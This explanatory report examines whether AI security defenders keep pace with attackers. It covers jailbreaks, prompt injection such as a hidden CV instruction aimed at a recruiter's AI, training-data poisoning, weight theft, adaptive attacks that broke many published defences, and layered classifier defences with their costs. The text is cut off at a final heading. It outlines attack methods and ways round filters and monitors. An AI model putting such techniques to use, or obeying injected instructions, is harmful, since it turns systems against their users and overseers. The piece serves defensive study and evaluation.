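# Whether AI security teams can keep pace with attackers and with new models

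## What AI security teams defend, and what keeping pace means

AI security means protecting AI models from people who want to misuse, hijack or steal them. AI security teams work in the companies that build the models, in government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and in some non-profits and start-ups. According to *AI security*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, the field's methods and mindset still resemble those of ordinary computer security.

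Ordinary software follows rules that programmers wrote, and it mostly does what they expect. The models that AI security teams protect learn their behaviour from examples. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, points out that even a model's designers cannot reliably predict how it will respond to a new input, including one very close to its training data, and that the same input can produce different answers on different days. So a security team cannot read through a model to find its vulnerabilities, and it cannot test every input. Meanwhile, developers release several major new models a year. Whether defenders can keep pace depends on the threat, on which of several speeds one measures, and on what counts as success.

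### Four threats

Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. A jailbreak is user input that gets the model to give that help anyway. For example, a user who expects the model to refuse to write a fraudulent email might instead ask for a passage in a novel in which a character writes one.

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, to turn the model against its user. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a note from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in his CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve him. This works because the model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one stream of text. It predicts the next word or fragment from everything before it, and nothing in its design distinguishes commands from data. Databases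 had a similar weakness, SQL injection, which engineers learned to fix by keeping commands and data apart. David C doubts that anyone can do the same for current language models.

Attackers can also poison training data by publishing web pages that a developer later collects. The model trained on those pages then misbehaves whenever a phrase the attacker chose appears. Rescorla cites an experiment by Souly and colleagues in which this took only 250 documents.

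The last threat is theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. An employee who copies the files to a personal account has taken the whole model, and anyone who receives them can run it unsupervised and remove its safeguards. Distillation is a slower way to get much of the model's ability. The attacker asks the model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of doing this through more than 3 million exchanges. Rescorla doubts that a provider can pick out all such traffic, noting that OpenAI was reportedly serving over 2 billion queries a day in 2025.

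### Layers of defence, and the people who test them

No single safeguard is reliable, so developers use several together, a strategy they call defence in depth. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, has the usual layers.

The first defense is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests. It includes adversarial training, where developers construct attacks and train the model to withstand them. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for governments, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the result a "cat and mouse" game, because developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it.

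Classifiers are separate models that screen the main model's inputs or outputs and block those they classify as dangerous. A classifier will block some harmless requests and miss some dangerous ones, and the team has to choose which error it prefers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifier then reaches only harmless requests and would have to get further to reach dangerous ones. The margin also causes refusals for honest users doing routine programming work.

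Monitoring catches some of what gets through. The developer reviews past use for signs of abuse and closes the accounts responsible, which is why Anthropic requires 30-day retention of Fable 5 customers' data. Abuse can also be hard to spot at this stage, for instance when a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests spread across separate conversations. Finally, the developer can limit who gets access. Anthropic released Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

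Stacking defenses is appealing because if three layers each miss one attack in ten, and their misses are independent, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. But attackers work to break that independence. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, a trade-press summary of an earlier edition of the safety report, mentions tests in which layered protections failed once attackers wrote prompts aimed at each filter in turn. The share of attacks that get past all three layers in a real system therefore lies somewhere between one in ten and one in a thousand, and only testing can determine it.

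The most useful layer of defense against prompt injection is ordinary, non-AI controls on what the system can do. David C recommends giving a model that reads email from strangers no more power than one would give those strangers. An attack may still fool the model, but it will do limited damage if the model has no access to systems such as payroll.

Most of these layers disappear with an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer publishes so that anyone can run and alter it. The user leaves out the classifiers, no company monitors use, and a little more training removes the model's tendency to refuse requests.

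Red teams test how well the layers hold by attacking a system with its owner's consent, and then help the owner fix the weaknesses they find. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, describes two years of such work at the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers pose as malicious users, look for new attacks, report them to the developer and work with it on fixes. They most want to find a universal jailbreak, one that works reliably across many harmful requests in a domain. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* requires such an attack to extract forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards would supply it. By late 2025 the Institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, though the time needed on the best-defended ones had risen from minutes to hours. Outside and internal testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before launch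 without finding a universal jailbreak, and at the end of June 2026 Anthropic still knew of none.

People disagree about which lesser jailbreaks should count. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker announced that he had jailbroken it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company denied this. Such disputes can't be settled until the developer says what the safeguards are for, and Anthropic has since published a list of the harms that Fable 5's classifiers are and are not designed to prevent.

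### Four speeds

People who argue about whether defenders are keeping up are often talking about different clocks.

One measure of pace is how quickly attackers find a way into a new model. They can succeed immediately, because they try the jailbreaks they already have on each new model. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to the testing group 0DIN worked on Fable 5 on its first day.

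How fast defenders can repair the damage depends on how the model or software is distributed. When a company hosts its model, it can change the safeguards on its own servers, and every user gets the new version at once. Ordinary software is slower to fix because users have to install the update. In April 2026, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that Firefox's developers had fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, and that defenders finally had a chance to win. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) agrees, provided that defenders can write the patches and get them to users quickly. Developers cannot repair an open-weight model once it is published, because they cannot recall the copies.

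New models come out regardless of where security testing stands, and each one makes earlier measurements out of date. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, held 78 model reports in early December 2026. The two newest, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, were dated 17 and 18 November. A new model can also come out in the middle of a study. The subtitle of *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, names Fable 5 and the older Opus 4.8, but its abstract also includes Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1.

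The remaining clock, which security teams don't control, measures how long a dangerous capability takes to spread from well-guarded models to models without safeguards. In late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute put the lag between the best closed and open models at four to eight months. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) put it at less than a year. Rescorla, writing in July 2026, estimated roughly six months to a year for the leading Chinese models, which are the best open-weight ones. The adaptation buffer is the time between a capability first appearing and its becoming cheap and widely available to malicious users. Society can use this time to fix software, write rules and prepare. The Institute argues that strong safeguards on the leading models lengthen the buffer but cannot make it permanent, because the cost of building a model of any given ability keeps falling.

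How quickly a team fixes a flaw is only one measure of whether it is keeping pace. Fixing a jailbreak within an hour achieves little if attackers can easily get the same help from an open-weight model. Taking three weeks to fix a flaw may do no harm if only the red team knew about it.

### Three standards of keeping pace

The strictest standard is that no known attack works. Hall counted 130 known jailbreaks that worked on Anthropic's Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5, which Anthropic withdrew before 0DIN had finished testing it. The count fell by more than nine-tenths, but Fable 5 still fails this standard. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it suspects no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks. The standard is not absurd, though, because websites came close to meeting it for SQL injection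 after a decade of breaches.

A small failure rate is not enough against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In Gray Swan's tests of help with chemical weapons, a single attempt broke Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards 5.7% of the time and GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% of the time. Ten independent attempts would succeed about 44% and 13% of the time, and fifty attempts at the lower rate would succeed about half the time. Real attempts are not independent. A prompt that has failed once will often fail again, while an attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts.

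A less demanding standard is that attacks should cost attackers more than they are worth. Browser makers have long used this standard. Mozilla admits that the industry never thought it could eliminate working exploits, and aimed to make them so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them. Anthropic similarly wants to make universal jailbreaks very expensive. The research group FAR.AI now ranks models by how much it would cost an attacker to break them reliably (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

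Keeping pace can also mean keeping the harm from attacks below a tolerable level. David C recommends this approach to prompt injection. He says organisations should reduce its likelihood and impact, and should not use a language model if the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. But somebody has to decide what level is tolerable, and that is difficult. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 after learning of a way round its safeguards, while Anthropic maintained that the model's risks were comparable to those of models already on sale. Both sides accepted that some jailbreak existed, but they had no agreed scale for how much it mattered. The industry has since begun to draft one. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wants to rate jailbreaks much as security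 engineers already rate software flaws, by how much capability they unlock, how broadly they work and how easily someone can use them.

A team can fail one of these standards and still meet the others, as an invented case shows. A company runs a model that must not help with invoice fraud. The company knows of a jailbreak that works, but each use takes $4,000 worth of skilled work, and monitoring closes the account after two days, in which a fraudster can steal about $1,500. Five people a year use it anyway, to show off or because they miscalculate, and their victims lose $7,500 in total. The company and its regulator have agreed to tolerate losses of up to $50,000. The team fails the strictest standard because a known attack works, but it comfortably meets the other two because the attack costs more than it earns and the losses are well below the agreed limit.

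Suppose someone posts a version of the jailbreak that anyone can copy for $50. Unless the team fixes the hole first, two hundred fraudsters use it, losses reach $300,000, and the team fails on both cost and harm. Or suppose the jailbreak stays expensive, but an open-weight model becomes able to do the same job. The harm then passes the limit even though the team's own defences are as good as before.

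The example also depends on fraudsters wanting money. A terrorist group may think one success is worth more than anything a defender can make it spend, and in biology a single successful attack could do more harm than is tolerable. Making attacks more expensive helps against such groups only if they can't afford them.

### Two claims and three views

Two claims about the future of this work need testing. One is that the race between attackers and defenders never ends, because each defence only prompts the next attack. The other is that success will mean fewer defenders are needed, and eventually none, although skilled people are in short supply for now. Both claims can be true, because an endless race might need fewer people every year if machines did most of the work of finding and fixing flaws.

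There are broadly three views on the first claim. Some hold that attackers will always find a way past new defenses. Davies, whose team has broken every model it has tried, says its attacks have grown more sophisticated each time defenders have made progress. Others, including Anthropic, think defenders can keep pace by making serious attacks require a lot of resources and catching most of the rest. The most hopeful view is that defenders can end the race. Mozilla holds this view about its own browser, Firefox, arguing that the defects are finite and defenders can now find them all. Mozilla is confident because Firefox's developers designed its code so that people could reason about it, but nobody designed the inside of a language model that way.

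## The case that attackers always have the last move

The pessimistic view is that attackers have the advantage because they act second. A security team has to settle on a defence before deploying it, and anyone who can send it inputs can then learn how it behaves. An attacker can adjust each attempt based on the result of the last, while the defence stays the same. The attacker also needs only one attempt to work, so the team has to stop them all. A defence that stopped every attack its designers could think of at release may therefore fail a week later against one they didn't think of.

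Suppose a company sells an AI agent that reads customers' email and can act on it, for instance by forwarding files or making payments. The company adds a classifier trained on thousands of known prompt injections. An attacker buys a subscription, sends test emails to his own account until one gets past the classifier, and then sends that one to the victim. This is an adaptive attack, because the attacker adjusts it to the particular defence. The injections used to train the classifier are fixed attacks. They were usually written against other models, and they don't change when they fail.

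Security engineers go further and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The principle comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in an 1883 work on military cryptography that a cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs leak, because armies capture equipment, employees change jobs, and anyone can buy a product and take it apart. An owner can replace a leaked key in minutes, but has to replace the whole system if its safety depended on a secret design. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) add another reason in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Unless the tester has full knowledge of the defence and plenty of computing power, a test result may reflect the tester's limits rather than the defence's strength.

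MELON, one of the defences they attacked, runs the agent twice, once on the user's real request and once on a harmless substitute. It raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action both times, since that action probably came from the outside material and not from the user. MELON's designers relied on the attacker not knowing about the substitute. But on one model, an automated attack that used no knowledge of MELON succeeded on 76% of tasks, rising to 95% when it used full knowledge of the defence.

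### The precedent in image recognition

The same argument has a longer history in image recognition. In 2013 and 2014 researchers showed that small, deliberate changes to a picture could make a model misidentify what was in it. They called such pictures adversarial examples. Other researchers proposed defences, often at leading conferences, but variants of simple, well-known attacks kept breaking them. In a single 2017 paper, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, and similar papers followed in 2018 and 2020. The designers had typically tested their defences against attacks that were not adapted to them.

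Aleksander Madry and colleagues did better by generating new attacks against the current version of the model at every stage of training, and training the model to withstand them. This gave it real resistance, but only to the type of attack used in training.

A short program can attack an image model better than any human can, because it can calculate how to change each pixel. Text is harder to attack automatically because words are discrete and a small change of wording can have a large, unpredictable effect. Automated attacks on language models were therefore slow and weak for years, and human testers routinely outdid them. Many developers tested their defences only against these weak attacks or old lists of jailbreaks, and reported excellent results. Nasr and colleagues consider this testing worse than what image researchers did a decade earlier.

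### Twelve defences, attacked again

In October 2025, a team that included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published a test of 12 existing defences, in which they attacked each one with methods adjusted to it. Most of the defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Each attack was a loop in which the attacker proposed some inputs, scored how close each came to working, and built the next batch from the best ones. The team used four families of attack, which differed mainly in who or what proposed the inputs. Gradient-based attacks use the target model's internals to calculate which changes to the text should help. Reinforcement learning attacks train a model to propose inputs by rewarding it for each success. Search-based attacks have a language model repeatedly rewrite the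 most promising attempts. In the fourth family, people wrote the attacks. More than 500 of them entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes, where they could see the agent's reaction to each attempt before writing the next.

Three of the defences add wording to the prompt. Spotlighting inserts markers to help the model tell the user's instructions from outside material, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that material. Fixed attacks had succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but the search attack succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. Contestants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. RPO, which adds text optimised automatically to prevent jailbreaks, failed against 98% of the reinforcement-learning attacks and 96% of the gradient-based ones.

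Three other defences, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, relied on training the model itself on examples of attacks. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded against Circuit Breakers on every request in the test and against StruQ in every case the team tried. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time, and the search attack raised that to 96%. Three of the four classifiers in the study missed more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, missed 71%. Data Sentinel, which like MELON relies on something hidden from the attacker, failed every time.

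The results for individual models are more informative than the headline result. The team ran the search attack on AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks such as managing a calendar or booking travel, with up to 800 tries per task. Success rates on two of the models were as follows.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search attack |
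|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (classifier) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so any defence tested on that model with that attack would have got a perfect score, even if it did nothing. The adaptive column shows that some defences did help. Spotlighting, which was nearly worthless on Gemini 2.5 Pro, cut successful attacks on GPT-5 Mini by more than a third. Nasr and colleagues believe a bigger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

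PIGuard held up best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% with no defense to 39%.

Human contestants did better than the automated search attack. On the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both faced, the search attack succeeded on 69%, while at least one contestant succeeded on every one. This count favours the contestants, since hundreds of them were trying and one success was enough, but attacks on a public product work the same way. In a contest challenge using a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that reasons before acting, the MELON defence cut the share of submissions that succeeded from 11.1% to 0.4%, a nearly thirtyfold reduction. Even at 0.4%, five hundred independent attempts have about an 87% chance of producing at least one success.

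### The following year

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) extended the test to agents that browse the web. On its test pages, an ordinary-looking pop-up asks the agent to sign in, allow notifications or confirm that it is human, but its button leads somewhere harmful. The attacker could revise the pop-up over ten rounds, based on how the defence reacted. Averaged over the defences, about 92% of the attacks succeeded, both on agents that see only screenshots and on agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields.

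Most of that 92% did not come from adaptation. The original pop-ups already worked about nine times in ten on undefended agents, and most of the defences barely reduced this. Few defences worked well enough against the original attack to test the claim that attackers overcome defences by adapting. The best example was SnapGuard, which inspects screenshots. On agents with the fuller view of the page, it held the original attack's success rate to 15.9%, and adaptation raised this to 80.6%. On screenshot-only agents, adaptation raised the success rate from 36.9% to 69.8% against a defence that shows the agent a few worked examples of caution.

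Zhang and colleagues also retrained one detector on their attack pages, and the success rate of the original attacks fell to zero. But the retrained detector also flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups for the screenshot-only agents and 77% for the others, up from about 1%, apparently because it had learned to flag pop-ups in general. A team could hardly deploy a detector with that many false alarms. The zero success rate was also measured on the original attack pages, before any attacker had adapted to the new detector.

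Jailbreak detectors have the same weakness when the attacker can see inside them. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues gave the attacker full access to HiddenDetect, a detector that looks for signs of refusal in a model's internal activity, and its detection rate fell almost to zero. Their own detector, which tracks how a prompt's internal representation changes from layer to layer, still caught 85% of attacks on one model when the attacker knew how it worked. That model was small and old, and the designers ran the test themselves, but earlier designers had skipped this kind of test.

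Defenders can respond with adversarial training on the attacks that succeeded, but a second finding from November 2026 suggests that a larger collection of attacks can give worse protection than a smaller one. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH. They ran two automated attack tools against the same small model. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the practice tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with methods that were in neither copy's training. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection followed the attacker on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy.

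The researchers think the tools had become stuck because a tool that finds a working trick keeps rewording it. The model then receives thousands of versions of a few attacks and learns little about the rest. *AutoPI* (2026) reports a similar result, with an automated attacker that succeeded more often than its rival but found fewer than a third as many distinct vulnerabilities.

The experiment compared collections from two different tools, so it can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the tool. It also doesn't show that training made the agent easier to hijack than an untrained one. The gap of eight tasks in forty could be partly due to chance, although the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers also built a tool that earns extra reward for finding new techniques. When agents had trained with it, attackers who kept rewriting their injections for about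 250 tries succeeded on at most 10% of the same 40 tasks. One hardened agent also completed slightly more ordinary work than before.

### A defence that held up better

The best evidence against the pessimists comes from people whose defences had already failed. Sizhe Chen was the lead author of both StruQ and Meta-SecAlign. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, October 2026) presents a successor. Chawin Sitawarin, who had worked on the search attack that broke Meta-SecAlign, is a co-author.

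They made two changes. Meta-SecAlign had learned from simple injections written to a template. For SecPO, an attacking model made up to 240 attempts at each training example, against the current state of the model under training, and the developers trained on the strongest result. This is close to what had worked for images. The other change concerns the target of training. Developers usually keep a model close to its original version so that it stays useful, but the original version obeys injections, so this also preserves the weakness. Chen and colleagues started from an imaginary perfect model, which would respond to a poisoned input exactly as the original model responds to the clean one:

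π_perfect(response | poisoned input) = π_original(response | clean input)

Here π stands for the probabilities a model gives to its possible responses. Nobody has the perfect model, but during training the developers know what each input looked like before they poisoned it, so they can give that clean input to the original model and use its probabilities as the reference.

They then ran the search attack from *The Attacker Moves Second*, again with up to 800 tries per task. It succeeded on 63 of 80 tasks (78.8%) against a model trained with Meta-SecAlign and on 7 of 80 (8.8%) against the same model trained with SecPO. They found no noticeable loss across nine tests of ordinary usefulness. Two other kinds of adaptive attack, tested on a different set of tasks, succeeded at most 12.5% of the time.

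These figures come from SecPO's own designers, who tested it against automated attackers. In the 2025 contest, people succeeded everywhere, including where the automated search had failed, so a low score against the search attack doesn't show how SecPO would do against five hundred contestants. Still, the attacker in SecPO's tests moved second and failed on most tasks. An improvement of this size is hard to reconcile with the idea that adaptation makes all defences equally useless.

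### When the attacker improves

A defence can also become weaker without any change to it. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested Google DeepMind's models and several open-weight models in November 2026. The attacker was a group of 16 agents that worked in pairs, shared notes and could look up each other's best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, the group had up to 320 tries to make the target take one specific action unrelated to the user's request.

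Older Gemini models used as attackers succeeded in almost no scenarios within 150 tries against Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest target. When Argon itself was the attacker, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 tries and in 34% with the full budget. A team that had tested Argon only with the older models would have found almost no weaknesses. Other targets did far worse than Argon against full-budget attacks. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 10% of them, and the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash resisted 1% each.

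The 34% overstates the danger to a customer. The researchers had switched off the defences that normally surround Google's models, and they chose harmless goals, such as recording a set of health readings, so that the target would not refuse just because the action looked malicious. In a smaller test that left the defences around Gemini 3.6 Flash on, a weaker attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 tries.

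Kurakin and colleagues also report that human red-teaming may be approaching its limit as a test, since attacks from Gray Swan's public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models. But that figure comes from replaying attacks that people had written against other models, and the 2025 study showed that testing against a fixed list of attacks can reveal little.

### How far the argument reaches

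Nasr and colleagues stop short of concluding that attackers always have the last move. They argue that developers test defences badly, and they hope that harder tests will lead to reliable defences. Breaking twelve defences doesn't show that another will break, though no experiment can prove a defence secure either. They also left out designs in which an agent fixes its plan before reading any outside material, because their attacks would have been bound to fail in most of the scenarios. *AutoDojo* (2026), which tried a cheaper adaptive attack on ten defences, found that some whole-system designs still gave protection.

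Whatever one thinks about the future of defence, a low attack success rate means little unless one knows how strong the attacker was. The Argon result also shows that even a good test goes out of date.

A fair objection to the 2025 study is that it tested defences mostly one at a time, while companies use several together, although the team reports that its attacks also got past combinations of classifiers. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tested a combination directly. Its defence marks the user's message as untrusted, reminds the model of its safety rules, and has the model reread its answer before releasing it. On a small Qwen model, fixed jailbreaks succeeded on 34.0% of harmful requests without the defence and 9.7% with it. An attacker with ten attempts succeeded on 74.3% without it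 and 45.0% with it. The defence therefore helped in both settings, but it reduced the success rate by a much smaller proportion against the attacker with ten attempts. It also made the model refuse 10 percentage points more of the harmless requests. The same small model wrote and checked the answers, so the two layers probably missed some of the same attacks. A company with separate, stronger classifiers should do better.

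A layer can even let attacks bypass the others. In an earlier version of the design, a classifier selected which requests were risky enough to need the other protections. It misclassified 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and those requests accounted for 73% of successful attacks.

Bayoumi and colleagues also tested how much the attacker gains from studying the defence. They hid the model's replies, so the attacker learned only that each attempt had failed. This attacker still beat the layered defence on 41 of 100 sampled requests, so most of the gain came from repeated attempts. This helps a company that monitors use, because 200 failed requests for help with a weapon stand out, and the company can close the account long before the attacker reaches the 800 tries allowed in the search attack.

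Monitoring helps less against prompt injection. The attacker in the email example tests his attack on his own account, where the only sign of it is some odd messages, and the victim receives only the finished version. He may not even need to test on the product the victim uses. The pop-ups that Zhang and colleagues tuned against one small model worked on two others between 84% and 95% of the time, without further changes. The replayed contest attacks on Gemini suggest that attacks transfer less easily to the strongest models.

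The 2025 study also put little limit on the attacker's computing. Its stated aim was to find out whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. It compares defences with ciphers, which an attacker could break only with more computing than anyone has. A defence that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours is not secure in that sense. Very few things outside cryptography meet that standard, and the browsers that people use for banking do not. Difficulty varied a good deal even within the study. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search typically needed 13 tries to find its first successful attack with no defence and 46 with PIGuard. The experiment was not designed to show whether such differences are large enough to deter attackers, which depends on money and motives.

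A company that hosts its model can repair the safeguards after a successful attack, and the attacker then has to look for another weakness, so the attack isn't necessarily the "last move." The harm depends on how long each attack keeps working and what the attacker can do in that time. A fix within days takes away most of the profit from defrauding many people, but it can't recover weapon instructions or a copy of the model's weights that the attacker already has.

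## The case that defenders keep pace by making attacks expensive

Most attackers have limited time, money and skill, so a safeguard can be useful without being perfect. It needs to make a working attack require more of these than most people have or are willing to use, and to slow the others down enough for the company to catch them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of models released in July, states this view clearly. The company accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and wants them to take considerable time and effort to find.

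Companies worry most about universal jailbreaks because serious harm usually takes many steps. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains that someone without training needs detailed help with nearly all of these steps and can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one. Suppose a project needs eight correct answers and a jailbreak has a 75% chance of getting each one. If the failures are independent, the attacker has only about a 10% chance of getting all eight, and may not know which answers are wrong.

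But once someone has found a universal jailbreak, it costs almost nothing to use again. One that took $5,000 worth of work to find costs only $5 per use if its finder can use or sell it a thousand times. The high cost of finding a jailbreak therefore deters people only if the company also notices the jailbreak and blocks it fairly soon.

The risk of losing an account also makes attacks more expensive. OpenAI reviews accounts that reach set risk thresholds and may restrict or ban them. Red-team tests generally understate what an outsider would have to spend, because nobody closes the testers' accounts. But outsiders can open new accounts, and may do much of their practice on another developer's model.

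### How classifiers lengthen the search

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented attempt to make attacks take more effort. The team starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. For example, the model may explain school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safeguards then writes many requests and answers under each rule. The team adds translations, paraphrases and versions in the style of known jailbreaks, and trains two classifiers on all of these examples. If a new danger appears, the team can add a rule and generate new examples.

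One classifier reads the user's request. The other reads the answer as the model writes it. At each word or fragment, it estimates whether the whole answer will be harmful, and it can stop the answer mid-sentence.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000 for getting it to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it, and none got all ten answers in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One reported attack seemed to succeed, but a software error had let the model keep writing briefly after the classifier flagged the answer.

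The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests, so the team built a more lenient version. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this version cut the jailbreak success rate in an automated test from 86% to 4.4%. That test used only fixed attacks, although some were new to the classifiers. Anthropic also mentions a bug bounty on the first generation that found one universal jailbreak.

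*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two weaknesses in the older design. Some attackers scattered a forbidden request across harmless-looking material and had the model reassemble it. Others had the model answer in code words, which looked harmless to a classifier that checked only the answer. The new design is meant to fix both weaknesses with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the request.

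Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the older system in 695,000 attempts, and 2 in the exchange classifier in 226,000. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions, and took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier got all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

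A jailbreak can also make the model less useful. Two attacks that disguised both requests and answers cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of advanced science from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. Much worse answers make an attack less worthwhile, but defenders can't count on this effect. OpenAI switched off its blocking to measure how its best automated jailbreak affected GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family. The model completed 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it.

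### What the defence costs its owner

The lenient version of the first classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and refused an extra 38 of every 10,000 requests from ordinary users. The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computing than the system it replaced. A company with hundreds of millions of users will hesitate to pay for the extra computing in every conversation.

Cunningham and colleagues reduce costs by running a cheap classifier on every conversation and an expensive one only on those the first flags. The cheap classifier costs about a third as much to run and flags about a tenth of the traffic, so the total is 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43% of the cost of running the expensive classifier on everything. The cheap classifier can be set to flag too many conversations, because a false alarm leads only to a second check that the user never notices.

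Most of the remaining compute went to the lightweight classifier, so the team replaced it with a probe, a simple formula that looks for signs of harmful content in the numbers the main model has already computed while writing its answer. The probe needs almost no extra compute, and it passed about 5.5% of traffic to the heavier classifier. Total compute fell from 43% to roughly 5.5% of what running the heavier classifier on all traffic would take, an eightfold reduction.

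The probe also tends to make different mistakes from the more compute-intensive classifier, so an attack that gets past one is less likely to get past the other. The final system averages their scores in an attempt to get independence between layers, which attackers try to break.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | User requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
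| Older system | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap and expensive classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and expensive classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is the firmest of these results. Anthropic says the final system uses about 1% as much computing as running the model, which removes one of the main reasons for not using the system.

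The evidence that the final system is also harder to break than the older one is weaker, because it rests on a single vulnerability. If the final system were no better, red-teamers would have found about four vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would still have had about a one-in-nine chance of finding one or none. The team also changed the questions and the rewards between tests.

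Anthropic reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the older system in the table refused only 0.073% of requests, so most of that drop came before the new design.

None of the bounty hunters found a jailbreak that got all eight answers from the version with two classifiers, one of which uses less compute than the other. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for this version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

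OpenAI protects GPT-5.6 in a similar way. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or hacking. A slower model, trained to reason about safety rules, then reads those conversations and can block the answer. The company says its cyber safeguards for Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. It admits that the safeguards also hinder honest users, who can retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

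### The price in expert hours

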